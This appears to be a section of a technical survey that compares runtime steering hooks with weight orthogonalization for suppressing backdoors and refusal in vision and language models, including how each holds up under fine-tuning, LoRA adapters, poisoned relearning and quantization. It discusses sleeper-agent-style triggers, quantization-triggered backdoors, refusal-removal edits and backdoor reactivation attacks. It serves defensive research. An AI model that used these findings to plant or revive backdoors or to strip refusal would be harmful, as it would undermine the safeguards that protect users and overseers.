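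A vision transformer splits an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, [CLS], collects information from the patches and determines the label. A backdoor makes the model assign any image with the trigger to a class the attacker chose. The trigger might be a small pattern in one place or a faint distortion of the whole image.

Karayalçin and colleagues studied 33 backdoored models with 12 layers each, trained on three standard image datasets. They assumed full knowledge of the trigger. At every layer, they subtracted the activations for a clean image from those for the same image with the trigger, and averaged the differences over many images. They computed one vector for the [CLS] token alone and another for all the tokens, with a separate part for each position.

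In the steering test, they subtracted one of these vectors from the activations of triggered images at a single layer. In the weight test, they orthogonalized the embedding layer and every attention and MLP output matrix against one direction. The table shows the share of triggered images the models then assigned to their original class.

| Dataset | Models | No defence (%) | Steering [CLS] only (%) | Steering all tokens (%) | Weight edit (%) |
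|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 2.3 | 22.8 | 70.6 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 2.6 | 19.7 | 39.5 | 51.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 0.8 | 21.6 | 51.9 | 56.4 |
| All | 33 | 2.1 | 21.3 | 53.8 | 64.7 |

The weight edit reduced the mean ASR from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. It failed on CIFAR-100 against an attack that blends a fixed picture into the whole image, but the ASR ended below 5% for every other attack. The edited models still misclassified many triggered images, partly because the trigger itself distorts the image.

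Steering looks much worse than weight orthogonalization when it acts on [CLS] alone, but the gap shrinks when steering acts on all tokens. On Tiny ImageNet, a single untuned subtraction came within 4.5 percentage points of an edit to every layer.

### Why the gap does not favour weight edits

One test used subtraction and the other used projection. Subtraction removes the same amount from every image, so when a trigger produces an unusually large shift, part of the shift remains. Projection removes the whole component, however large it is.

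The two interventions also covered different parts of the model. Subtracting the direction from [CLS] at one layer leaves the trigger's information in the image patches, and attention can copy it back into [CLS] at the next layer. The weight edit stops the matrices at every layer from writing the direction to any token. This difference in coverage probably explains much of the gap between 21.3% and 64.7%, and it is independent of whether the intervention is in a hook or in the weights.

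To choose the steering layer, Karayalçin and colleagues measured how often adding the vector at each layer activated the backdoor on a clean image, and how often subtracting it restored the right label on a triggered image. They added the two percentages and picked the layer where the total rose most from the layer before, which is not necessarily the layer where steering works best. For example, if the totals at layers 4 to 7 were 20, 90, 120 and 130, they would pick layer 5, where the total rises by 70, even though steering works best at layer 7.

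That rule suits their goal of finding where a model starts to represent the trigger. They note that the share of restored labels often keeps rising in later layers. They also say that steering is sensitive to its settings, and that they neither tuned those settings nor steered at several layers because they were not trying to maximize its performance.

Steering and weight orthogonalization may also have used different directions. The vector for all tokens can shift each position differently, but a weight edit must use the same direction at every position because every token passes through the same matrices. The edit therefore presumably used the [CLS] vector, whose length fits those matrices.

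The proof of equivalence is a more direct reason not to rank the methods. If Karayalçin and colleagues had used hooks to project out the same direction after every write, the model would have been nearly the same as with the weight edit. The match might not be exact, because a vision transformer also adds biases and position embeddings, which their description of the edit does not mention. But these do not depend on the image, so they cannot carry the trigger. A runtime projection would probably also have had an ASR close to 6.7%.

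The experiment supports two narrower conclusions. Removing a single direction throughout a vision transformer suppresses most of these backdoors with little loss of clean accuracy, and subtracting an average difference at one layer often does not fully suppress them.

### What a matched comparison would need

A fair test has to separate the choice of operation from the choice of where to store it. Four versions of the same backdoored model would do this:

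| Operation | At runtime | In the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the component along b | A hook changes each writer's output x to x − b(bᵀx) | W − bbᵀW, with output biases projected too |
| Subtract a fixed vector v | A hook changes the chosen layer's output x to x − v | The same layer's bias includes −v |

Comparing the rows would show which operation works better, and comparing the columns would show whether storing it in the weights makes any difference. The vision experiment compared the upper right of this table with the lower left, so it changed both at once. (The steering in that experiment also has no exact counterpart in a bias, because it treated tokens differently.)

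All four versions should use the same direction, with v a multiple of b, and cover the same layers. Offsets add up in the residual stream, so an experimenter who subtracts at several layers should divide the total offset among them. A partial projection must also have the same strength at runtime and in the weights.

Hooks should act on every token of the prompt and the answer, since the stored versions do. The experimenter should choose the layers and strengths on one set of prompts and test all four versions on another, with and without the trigger. Random directions should go through the same procedure, as in the experiments by Yu and colleagues, to show how much any disturbance of that size achieves.

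Experimenters should report more than the attack success rate (ASR). The replication on Llama and Qwen shows that steering can eliminate the planted sentence and still leave most requests unanswered, so they should compare each answer with the model's answer to the same prompt without the trigger. Kim and colleagues found that removing a backdoor direction can weaken refusal, so they should also test the model on harmful requests.

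The two versions in each row should agree almost exactly, so a visible difference would suggest a mistake, such as an edit that missed a component that writes to the residual stream. A fifth version, with hooks on the residual stream itself, would be more informative, because many runtime defences work this way and the results can differ from those of the weight edit when the conditions of the equivalence proof fail.

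None of the experiments on language-model backdoors described so far compares runtime steering with a matching weight edit. Kim and colleagues only edited weights, while Yu and colleagues, Oozeer and colleagues, and Mahmoud and colleagues only steered at runtime. The code for NEEDLE is public, so a researcher could start by using hooks to apply its main edit at runtime to the same six backdoors.

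## What later fine-tuning does to each method

Developers often fine-tune a model again after release. A runtime projection and a matching weight edit that behaved identically when a defender tested them can then behave differently, because fine-tuning changes the weights that hold the edit. It can also change which directions the model relies on. The most detailed evidence comes from Glass and colleagues, whose edits targeted refusal and brevity, not backdoors.

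### Refusal and brevity edits under further training

Glass and colleagues edited each of five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, once to suppress refusal and once to shorten its answers. They then trained the edited models further in one of two ways, both of which could change all the weights.

The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. Glass and colleagues estimate that about 0.1% of its answers are refusals, or roughly 260 in this sample. The second was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model writes its own answers and a separate reward model scores them. Some of the prompts were harmful, and the reward model gave low scores to harmful answers. Both methods therefore pushed slightly against the refusal edit, as the researchers intended.

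The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful prompts that each model refused. The last column is a control in which the unedited model received the same supervised training.

| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then SFT | Edited, then RLHF | Unedited, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 | 99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 | 96 |
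| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 | 98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 | 79 |
| Mean | 90 | 6 | 61 | 7 | 94 |

They summarise each run with a preservation score:

preservation = (R_original − R_trained) / (R_original − R_edited)

where R is the refusal rate. A score of 1 means that the edit kept its whole effect, and 0 means that the model went back to its original refusal rate. For Llama-3.1-8B after supervised fine-tuning, the score is (96 − 51)/(96 − 1) = 0.47. The mean was 0.31 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.98 after RLHF.

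This does not show that RLHF is the safer kind of training for an edit. Glass and colleagues warn against comparing the two because the datasets and settings differed. The RLHF runs used fewer than half as many steps and a tenth of the learning rate. The edited models also refused so rarely that RLHF had few refusals to reward, whereas OpenOrca already contained refusals.

The control matters most for SOLAR. After supervised fine-tuning, the edited SOLAR still refused 17 percentage points less often than the unedited one, so the edit had kept some of its effect. Its preservation score of −0.04 does not reflect this, because fine-tuning alone raised the unedited model's refusal rate from 60% to 79%. Across all five models the gap was 33 points, so the edits had lost much of their effect but not all of it.

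The brevity results are less uniform. The figures are mean answer lengths in tokens, on prompts that asked for a brief summary.

| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then SFT | Edited, then RLHF | Unedited, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 85.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 | 131.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 | 121.4 |
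| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 | 30.0 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 | 111.6 |
| Mean | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 | 95.9 |

After RLHF, all five edited models still gave short answers, and the control shows that RLHF alone would not have made them so short. After supervised fine-tuning, the three Llama models still gave short answers, but SOLAR's answers returned to their original length and Qwen's returned most of the way.

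Glass and colleagues conclude that an edit degrades more when the training data counteract it, since OpenOrca contains refusals but little that directly discourages short answers. The averages fit this explanation, but the SOLAR results do not fit it well. The study also has no control showing how supervised fine-tuning changes answer length in an unedited model. Two edited Llama models gave even shorter answers after fine-tuning than before it, so the training itself could account for some of the apparent preservation.

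### How behaviour returns around an intact edit

Training could have restored refusal by undoing the edit. Glass and colleagues checked this with two measurements on the edited attention and MLP output matrices. The vector recovery ratio compares how strongly the matrices write along the direction b at each stage:

ρ = (‖bᵀW_trained‖ − ‖bᵀW_edited‖) / (‖bᵀW_original‖ − ‖bᵀW_edited‖)

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector. The ratio is 0 if the matrices write along b no more strongly than they did just after the edit, and 1 if they are back at full strength. It averaged 0.4% over 20 runs and never exceeded 2%.

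The other measurement, the reversal fraction, compares E, the change that the edit made to the weights, with U, the change that training made:

reversal = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

Here ⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the products of the two matrices' matching entries. The fraction would be 100% if training had cancelled the edit exactly. Its mean was 0.09% and its maximum was 0.79%.

However, training changed what the matrices write along b about 2.9 times as much as what they write along a random direction. The vector bᵀW determines which intermediate activations make a matrix write along b. But the pattern that training added to this vector was very little like the old one, with a mean cosine of 0.071 between them in the six runs where the comparison was direct.

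A plausible explanation is that removing b cuts a connection between recognising a harmful request and producing a refusal, but leaves the model able to do both. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples of refusals may be enough to reconnect them, and many connections besides the old one would lower the training loss. Glass and colleagues suggest that the model may reuse existing circuits, but they did not trace the new connection.

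They also did not test whether removing b a second time would stop the refusals again, which matters for choosing between the two methods. A hook would still remove b if the trained model writes it again in response to different inputs, but a hook on b would fail along with the edit if the model now refuses through another direction. The small vector recovery ratio suggests other directions but isn't conclusive, because a small change in weights can have a large effect on inputs that match it closely. The measurements also left out the embedding and the matrices through which attention reads the stream.

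### An added adapter can write the direction again

Algebra shows what a hook can do here that an edit cannot. Let W′ be an edited matrix, so that bᵀW′ = 0, and suppose that a customer trains a LoRA adapter on top of it. The combined output is W′z + BAz, where B and A are the adapter's two thin matrices. Its component along b is

bᵀ(W′ + BA)z = (bᵀB)(Az)

The right-hand side does not depend on the edit. The component along b is zero for every input only if the adapter writes nothing in that direction, which ordinary training does not ensure. The same is true of full fine-tuning, with any update U in place of BA.

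In the earlier example, b = (0.6, 0.8) and the edited matrix turns z = (1, 1) into (−1.6, 1.2), which has no component along b. Suppose the adapter has column B = (3, 4) and row A = (1.9, −1.1). Then Az = 0.8, so the adapter adds (2.4, 3.2) and the output becomes (0.8, 4.4). Its component along b is 4, compared with 6 before the edit. A hook would subtract 4b = (2.4, 3.2) and return the output to (−1.6, 1.2).

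The reversal fraction for this adapter is exactly zero because A is perpendicular to the original bᵀW, (2.2, 3.8). So a matrix can write strongly along a removed direction even though training has reversed none of the edit. The vector recovery ratio would reveal this because it measures everything the matrix writes along b.

The hook has to act on the sum of W′z and the adapter's output, because if it acts on W′z alone, it misses the adapter. A defender who has the adapter can get the same protection in the weights by also orthogonalizing B against b. This has to be repeated for each new adapter, whereas the hook covers all later adapters.

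Training on poisoned examples can push the weights back along a removed direction. When Fu and Gao projected one direction out of each module of a backdoored adapter and began training it on the backdoor again, the first gradient had a component along the removed direction in all 168 modules. On average, that direction received 3.5% of the gradient's squared length, about 31 times the share a random direction would get. The other 96.5% lay in other directions, so a hook that blocked the removed direction would still leave training many other directions to use.

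### Directions that go stale

Fine-tuning can also move the direction that a hook was built to remove. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the refusal direction in three models during instruction fine-tuning. The direction drifted in all three, most strongly early in training, and the drift was consistently strong in the deeper layers.

A direction found before fine-tuning can still work afterwards. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen refusal in a Llama-2 chat model fine-tuned on medical data by amplifying a refusal direction in the weights of one layer. GCG, an automated jailbreak attack, succeeded 31% of the time without the change and 25% of the time with a direction estimated from the medical model itself. The original model's direction lowered the rate to 4%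 when applied at the layer where the medical model's own direction was found, but only to 20% at the layer it was taken from. A hook that acts on a single layer can therefore be at the wrong layer after fine-tuning, even if its direction still works.

That experiment strengthened refusal, which is easier than suppressing a behaviour because it only requires acting on one route that still works. Suppression has to block every route the model can use to produce the behaviour.

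Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in turn (writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions). In some runs they mixed in examples of refusals and of harmless requests answered normally. After each task they tested suppression by re-estimating the refusal direction and removing it from every activation. In the Llama models trained with the added examples, refusal largely survived, even though the direction came from the same model being tested.

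This is the best evidence here that training can change a behaviour so that a single-direction hook no longer works on it. The evidence is limited because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado always took the direction from the same layer and token position, and another choice might have worked better. Their mix also contained 500 of these extra examples for every 5,000 task examples, far more than the share of refusals in OpenOrca. They also found that the models with the fewest harmful answers were not the ones whose refusal direction had moved least, so a defender can't use the angle between the old and new directions to judge whether a behaviour has changed.

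Whether the hook is attached during training probably matters too. A hooked matrix outputs P(Wz), where P removes the component along b. Any part of a weight change that writes along b has no effect on that output, so training gets no signal to restore it. If the data reward the suppressed behaviour, the model can learn it only through other directions. With the hook detached, the model already shows the behaviour, so training is less likely to develop it through other directions. A defender would therefore do better to train without the hook and attach it afterwards. Glass and colleagues could have tested this on the unedited models that still refused 94% of harmful prompts after supervised fine-tuning, but they did not steer those models.

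### Ordinary data and backdoors

Refusal is a hard test for a weight edit because ordinary training data contain refusals, but they rarely contain a backdoor's trigger together with the behaviour it sets off. If the trigger is a common phrase, it will mostly appear next to normal answers, and training on those answers reinforces the edit. Fine-tuning should therefore put less pressure on the model to restore a removed backdoor than to restore refusal. This is an inference that Kim and colleagues did not test for NEEDLE, and no other experiment described so far trains an edited language model on clean data and then measures the ASR.

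Later fine-tuning might restore a backdoor that a weight edit has suppressed. If the backdoor makes the model refuse harmless requests, refusals in ordinary data could help to bring it back, although they alone would not teach the model to respond to the trigger. SOLAR lost its brevity after fine-tuning on data that did not obviously oppose brevity. In the sleeper-agent replication, backdoors that fine-tuning had suppressed sometimes returned without any new poisoned examples. A weight edit suppresses a backdoor differently from fine-tuning, but it can also leave the model able to recognise the trigger.

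### Relearning from poisoned examples

In several experiments, researchers applied a harsher test by training the cleaned model on the backdoor again. Fu and Gao merged each cleaned adapter into its base model, attached a fresh adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) on 12 prompts after each pass through the examples.

| Starting model | ASR after 1 epoch (%) | ASR after 2 epochs (%) | Loss in first epoch |
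|---|---|---|---|
| Clean base model | 0 | 100 | 2.270 |
| One direction per module removed | 100 | 100 | 0.399 |
| Li and Kim's method, two versions | 97.2 / 91.7 | 100 / 100 | 0.685 / 0.480 |
| Six directions removed from inputs and outputs | 0 | 100 | 1.981 |
| Harmless adapter, never backdoored | 0 | 41.7 | 3.020 |
| Six directions removed, harmless ones added | 0 | 25.0 | 2.646 |

All the cleaned models started at an ASR of 0%, and all the models in the table reached 100% by the third epoch.

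Five examples and two epochs were enough to plant the backdoor in the clean base model, so no removal method could be expected to prevent that. The test can show whether a treated model relearns the backdoor faster than the clean model learns it. The model with one direction removed per module was clearly faster. Its backdoor returned after a single epoch, and its loss on the poisoned examples was already low. The same happened with other kinds of trigger, including ordinary business phrases and clauses at the start of a prompt.

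Fu and Gao traced the head start to what the projection had left behind. After they removed one direction, the adapter's response to the trigger still had 58% of its original length. They then removed further directions one at a time, from both the inputs and the outputs of the adapter. As the remainder fell to 12%, the ASR after one epoch fell from 100% to 0%. The adapter's size did not cause the head start. Making the adapter much larger with random noise did not slow relearning, but randomly rotating its output directions, which kept its size the same, removed the head start.

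Fu and Gao did not test hooks, but a hook on the first direction probably would not have removed the head start either, because the remaining response lies in directions that the hook would not affect.

Removing more directions would also remove much of what a useful adapter had learned, since six rounds of projection took away 67% of the length of the adapter's output matrices. It also didn't always work. When Fu and Gao removed six directions in InternLM2.5-1.8B, the backdoor still came back after one epoch.

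The last row of the table shows the result of replacing the removed directions with directions from a harmless adapter. The replacements raise the initial loss on the poisoned examples, so the backdoor takes longer to learn. The 25% in that row is only 3 of 12 prompts. In a larger test with 50 prompts and three random seeds, the figure was 43%, about the same as the 42% for the harmless adapter alone.

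*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* reports a more favourable result for projection. When defended models were retrained on 10 to 500 poisoned examples, 50 were enough to bring back a high ASR after two pruning defences, but the ASR rose much more slowly after projection. This projection works on the input side, subtracting ΔW·DDᵀ from the weight update ΔW so that the update no longer responds to the suspicious directions D, whereas weight orthogonalization controls what a matrix outputs. That difference could make the backdoor harder to restart, but the models and attacks also differ from Fu and Gao's. The comparison also lacks a clean model, so it can't show whether a model relearns the backdoor after projection faster than a clean model would learn it.

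An attacker may be able to reactivate a backdoor without retraining the model. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) describes an attack that only queries a purified model and computes a small change to each input that triggers the backdoor again. An early version also worked on clean models, so the final version penalises changes that affect them. The attack therefore exploits something particular to models that once had a backdoor.

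### Recomputing the direction

Glass and colleagues recommend runtime steering over a stored weight edit wherever hooks are available, because a defender can recompute the steering vector after fine-tuning "without risk of degradation". The experiment by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado suggests that this claim is too optimistic, since a recomputed direction may no longer control the behaviour.

A defender who holds the trained weights can also redo a weight edit by estimating a new direction and orthogonalizing the matrices again. The hook's main advantage is that the defender can switch it off. Kim and colleagues got their best estimates of a backdoor direction from responses that contained the unwanted behaviour. If a weight edit has reduced the ASR to zero, triggered prompts produce normal answers, and the difference between triggered and untriggered prompts may reflect little more than the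 trigger itself. A hook leaves the backdoor in the weights, so the defender can detach the hook, collect the bad responses and measure the direction again.

Both routes require the trigger. This is no obstacle for refusal, because anyone can collect harmful and harmless requests. But the person fine-tuning a backdoored model may be a customer who has never seen the trigger and may not know there was one. Fu and Gao's trigger-free estimate may not help, because the strongest direction in a customer's adapter could come from the customer's own task.

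## What quantization does to each method

People who run a model often quantize it, storing its weights in fewer bits (typically 8 or 4 instead of 16) to save memory. This rounds every weight to the nearest value the smaller format can represent, which can weaken a weight edit. A steering hook acts later, on activations that the rounded weights have already produced.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, write the usual rule as

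Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Here N is the number of bits, max|w| is the largest absolute weight in a group that shares a grid, and Δ is the distance between neighbouring grid points. If the largest absolute weight is 200, the points are 25 apart at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits.

### How rounding restores part of a removed direction

Suppose one column of a writer is w = (1.0, 0.5) and the backdoor direction is again b = (0.6, 0.8). The column has a component of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 along b. Projection leaves (0.4, −0.3), which has no component along b. Rounding to a grid with points 0.25 apart gives (0.5, −0.25), whose component along b is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. A tenth of the removed component has come back, so the leakage is 10%.

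Rounding adds an error matrix E to the edited matrix W′. Since bᵀW′ is zero, the rounded matrix's component along b is bᵀE. Rounding handles each weight separately, so the errors need not be perpendicular to b.

A hook on the output of a quantized writer matrix avoids this problem. It subtracts the output's entire component along b, including any part introduced by rounding the weights. This assumes that activations stay in a precise format, as they do in weight-only quantization. Systems that also round activations could let a little of b back in after the hook. An additive offset stored in a bias is also fairly safe, because common formats quantize the matrices and leave biases at 16 bits.

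### Leakage in a 320-billion-parameter model

Shi and colleagues made the most direct measurement, though they studied refusal rather than a backdoor. They used GLM-5.3-Flash, which is released with most of its weights in an 8-bit floating-point format, including 12,442 of the 12,479 matrices that write to the residual stream. They compared edited weights with hooks that removed the same direction from those matrices' outputs without rounding any weights.

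| Version | Leakage in a sample matrix | Share of harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Hooks on all writers | – | 0.031 |
| All writers edited, 8 correction passes | 13.4% | 0.188 |
| All writers edited, 32 correction passes | 5.2% | 0.094 |
| Hooks on attention writers only | – | 0.812 |
| Attention writers only edited | About 1% in most | 0.828 |

The extra correction passes closed about three fifths of the gap between the edited weights and the hooks. They also changed the weights by 2.79% instead of 2.15%, and further passes reduced leakage only slowly. After editing, the highest leakage in any 8-bit matrix was 14.9%, which was more than in the sample matrix. The highest in any 16-bit matrix was 2.4%.

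The first three refusal rates match 2, 12 and 6 refusals out of 64 prompts, the size of one of the held-out sets. If the rates were measured on that set, chance could explain some of the improvement from the extra passes, but it is less likely to explain the difference between 2 and 12 refusals.

When only the attention writers were edited, the gap was negligible, equivalent to a single prompt. Shi and colleagues attribute this to 34 of those 45 writers being stored in 16 bits, and argue that leakage accumulates when the edit covers thousands of 8-bit matrices. Only 8 of the 288 experts in a layer act on any one token, but over all the layers that is still several hundred leaking matrices. Another, simpler reason for the small gap is that editing attention alone removed little refusal in this model, as the earlier comparison of missed writers showed, so leakage could restore little of it.

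### Editing before or after quantization

A defender can edit the full-precision weights and then quantize them, or edit an already quantized model and store the result in the same format. The order matters because a quantized model's weights sit exactly on grid points, so rounding undoes any edit that moves a weight less than half the distance to the next grid point.

For example, a full-precision column of (0.13, 0.09) has a component of 0.15 along b. Editing it first leaves (0.04, −0.03), which rounds to (0, 0) in steps of 0.25, so nothing remains along b. Quantizing first gives (0.25, 0), whose component along b is also 0.15. Projection then gives (0.16, −0.12), but rounding returns this to (0.25, 0) and undoes the edit. A hook on the quantized model would also produce (0.16, −0.12), but without rounding it back to the grid, so the component along b would stay at zero.

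This example is extreme. In the previous one, the column (1.0, 0.5) was already on the grid, so both orders give the same leakage of 10%. Still, the effect probably explains some of the leakage in GLM-5.3-Flash, whose weights were stored in 8 bits before the edit.

The leaked part can also respond to different inputs. When a defender edits before quantizing, the rounding errors are largely unrelated to what the matrix used to write along b, so the leaked part responds to more or less arbitrary inputs. If weights instead return to their old values, they restore some of the original response, which for a backdoor would include the response to the trigger.

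| Order of work | What remains along b | Refusal rate in GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Edit, then quantize | Rounding errors | No measurement |
| Quantize, then edit in the same format | Rounding errors, plus edits too small to change a weight | 0.188, or 0.094 with more passes |
| Quantize, then attach hooks to writers | Nothing, if activations stay precise | 0.031 |

A defender who has the full-precision weights should therefore edit them before quantizing. A defender who has only a quantized copy will probably get a cleaner result from runtime steering.

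### Unlearning that quantization reversed

The concern that quantization can undo a change to a model's weights goes back to research on machine unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular data. Zhang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. With methods also designed to preserve the model's general usefulness, the model retained an average of 21% of the knowledge it was meant to forget before quantization and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

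Results at 8 bits were close to those at full precision. GPTQ and AWQ, two more advanced 4-bit methods, use sample text to reduce rounding errors, but they restored about as much knowledge as simple rounding did.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to small weight updates. Unlearning methods use low learning rates to avoid damaging the model, so most weights barely change, and the original and unlearned models round to nearly the same values. For example, if the largest weight is 200, 4-bit quantization rounds every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 to zero, while 8-bit quantization does so only for weights between about −0.8 and 0.8.

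A weight change smaller than a full step can still be visible after rounding, because a weight close to the boundary between two grid points needs only a tiny change to cross it. The claim that a change must exceed a full step is therefore too strict. If every weight moves by a tenth of a step, about one in ten will cross a boundary and move by a whole step. Rounding preserves the update on average, but adds a lot of noise.

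Later work supports both parts of this account. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, agree that ordinary fine-tuning often changes the weights too little to survive 4-bit rounding, and they preserve the update by concentrating it in LoRA adapters. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) instead attributes the problem to sharp directions in weight space, along which a little noise can undo the forgetting.

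*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Quantization to 8 bits was harmless, but quantization to 4 bits brought back forgotten content even in models that had passed audits at 16 bits. None of the methods combined strong forgetting, good general performance and robustness to quantization.

Projecting out the direction b also changes individual weights very little. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, a typical entry of b is about 1/64. If a matrix writes along b about as strongly as along any other direction, projection changes a typical weight by about 1/64 of its size, far less than a 4-bit quantization step.

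Orthogonalization changes each weight in a column in proportion to the matching entry of b, so thousands of tiny changes add up to exactly the component that the defender wants to remove. Rounding errors have no such pattern, so they largely cancel along b. An unlearning update, by contrast, spreads over many directions in many matrices, and the forgetting may depend on all of them together.

This allows a rough estimate of the leakage when a defender edits before quantizing. Random rounding errors typically leave a component of Δ/√12 along b, or about 0.29 of a step. If the largest weight is four times the typical size, a step is half a typical weight at 4 bits and about 3% of one at 8 bits. The leakage is then about 14% at 4 bits and 0.9% at 8 bits, and less in a matrix that writes strongly along b. So a projection should survive 8-bit quantization well, but some of the direction is likely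 to return at 4 bits.

### Directions measured at another precision

Both methods also depend on having the right direction, and quantization can change it. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, extracted steering vectors for sentiment and for the length of the model's reasoning from four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, separately at each precision. The cosine similarity to the 16-bit vectors was 0.989 to 0.998 for the 8-bit vectors and 0.945 to 0.990 for those from NF4, a common 4-bit format.

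These cosines are high, but ablation is sensitive to small errors in direction. If the removed direction has a cosine of c with the true one, a share 1 − c² of an activation along the true direction remains. That share is 2.2% at a cosine of 0.989 and 10.7% at 0.945, which is similar to the leakage in GLM-5.3-Flash. The error affects a hook that uses an old direction as much as it affects a weight edit.

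Bhandari and Wade did not apply the 16-bit vectors to the quantized models. Makarov (2026) tested that kind of transfer in *One Vector or Many?*, steering two 2-billion-parameter models away from toxic text. The intervention grouped activations into 32 clusters and moved each token according to its nearest clusters, so it was more complicated than a single vector. Transferring the intervention from full precision to NF4 produced no significant increase in toxicity compared with refitting it on the quantized model. The data rule out any increase larger than 14% of the toxicity that remained under ordinary additive steering.

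Directions measured on a quantized model seem to work on the higher-precision model too, at least for refusal. *Projected Abliteration* (2025) reports that a direction measured on a 4-bit copy of Gemma 3 12B was effective on the 16-bit model, and that refusal directions in another 12-billion-parameter model were similar at both precisions. This is likely because averaging over many prompts cancels much of the rounding error, as the post also suggests.

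None of these directions belonged to a backdoor. A defender who knows the trigger can avoid the uncertainty by re-estimating the direction on the quantized model, if the backdoor still works there.

### Backdoors in quantized models

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test whether a backdoor removed from a language model stays removed after 4-bit or 8-bit quantization. Kim and colleagues trained their backdoored models in a 16-bit format, and the NEEDLE results described earlier do not include quantized models. After quantization, NEEDLE's main edit should leak along b much as an ordinary projection does. Its fitted correction may be more vulnerable to rounding, but the correction contributed little to the results.

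Such a test would need a quantized copy of the unedited model as a control, because quantization alone can change the attack success rate (ASR). *CROW* (2024), which introduced the fine-tuning defence of that name, also tested 4-bit quantization by itself as a defence. The table shows results for backdoors that make models refuse requests. The last two columns cover a single trigger modelled on *Sleeper Agents*.

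| Model | Mean ASR over five attacks (%) | After quantization (%) | ASR with the sleeper trigger (%) | After quantization (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 84.1 | 39.5 | 54.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 90.1 | 65.5 | 92.7 | 62.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 85.3 | 83.3 | 58.3 | 94.2 |

On Llama-2-7B, a defender could mistake the effect of quantization for the success of an edit. On Mistral-7B, quantization made the sleeper backdoor much stronger, so a higher ASR would not necessarily mean that leakage had undone the edit. Performance on clean prompts should also be compared with that of a quantized model without the edit, because Bhandari and Wade found that NF4 quantization alone lowered one Mistral model's accuracy on math problems from 54.5% to 36.5%.

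A weight edit can survive coarse quantization but fail at a finer precision. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) edited weights to plant backdoors in models that take images and text, and one backdoor kept an ASR of 96% at 4 bits but stopped working at 8 bits. The tests used only 50 samples per model and covered edits that add a behaviour rather than remove one, but they are a reason to test each quantization format separately.

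Quantization can also make a backdoor harder to detect. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) found that backdoors in image classifiers kept an attack success rate above 90% at 8 and 4 bits. The detection methods it tested succeeded in 2 of 10 experiments at full precision and in none at 8 bits.

In a related attack, quantization replaces the trigger. The model behaves normally at full precision but misbehaves on ordinary prompts once it is quantized, so a defender who looks for a direction in the full-precision model has no bad behaviour to measure. The format also matters here. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) measured how well attacks built for an 8-bit format transferred to NF4, and reported scores of 0.552 for one translation model and 0.063 for another.

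Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, counter this attack by comparing each matrix W with its quantized version Q(W) on the same inputs. They find the main directions in which the outputs differ and put them in the columns of a matrix B. They then restore the full-precision output along those directions:

x = Q(W)z + BBᵀ(W − Q(W))z

The method needs only benign prompts, and the correction is a small adapter stored beside the quantized weights. With 32 directions per matrix, it reduced Qwen2.5-3B's compliance with harmful requests under one attack from 88.2% to 2.4%. The weakest result was on Gemma-2-2B, where compliance was still 9.8% after the correction. The method would not remove an ordinary backdoor, because the full-precision model it copies would also have the backdoor.

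A defender could use the same formula to reduce leakage by orthogonalizing a full-precision matrix against b, quantizing the result W′, and restoring only the direction b. Since bᵀW′ is zero, the correction becomes −b(bᵀQ(W′))z, the same change a hook on the quantized writer would make. If a 16-bit adapter stored this correction, the baked-in edit would have almost no leakage. Seo and colleagues did not test this use, and their method chooses its directions from benign prompts, so it might not select b by itself.

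## Running costs and who controls the intervention

A model with edited weights runs exactly as fast as the original because its matrices keep the same shape. A steering hook adds a tiny amount of arithmetic for each token, but measured slowdowns range from about 1% to several times the normal time per token, depending mainly on how the hook fits into the serving software.

### The arithmetic of a projection

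The hook computes b · x with one multiplication and about one addition for each of the d numbers in x, or roughly 2d operations. Scaling b by the result and subtracting that from x takes another 2d. One projection therefore takes about 4d operations, or 16,384 when d = 4,096. A model with 32 layers has 65 places to project, one after the embedding and two in each layer, so projecting at all of them takes about 1.06 million operations per token.

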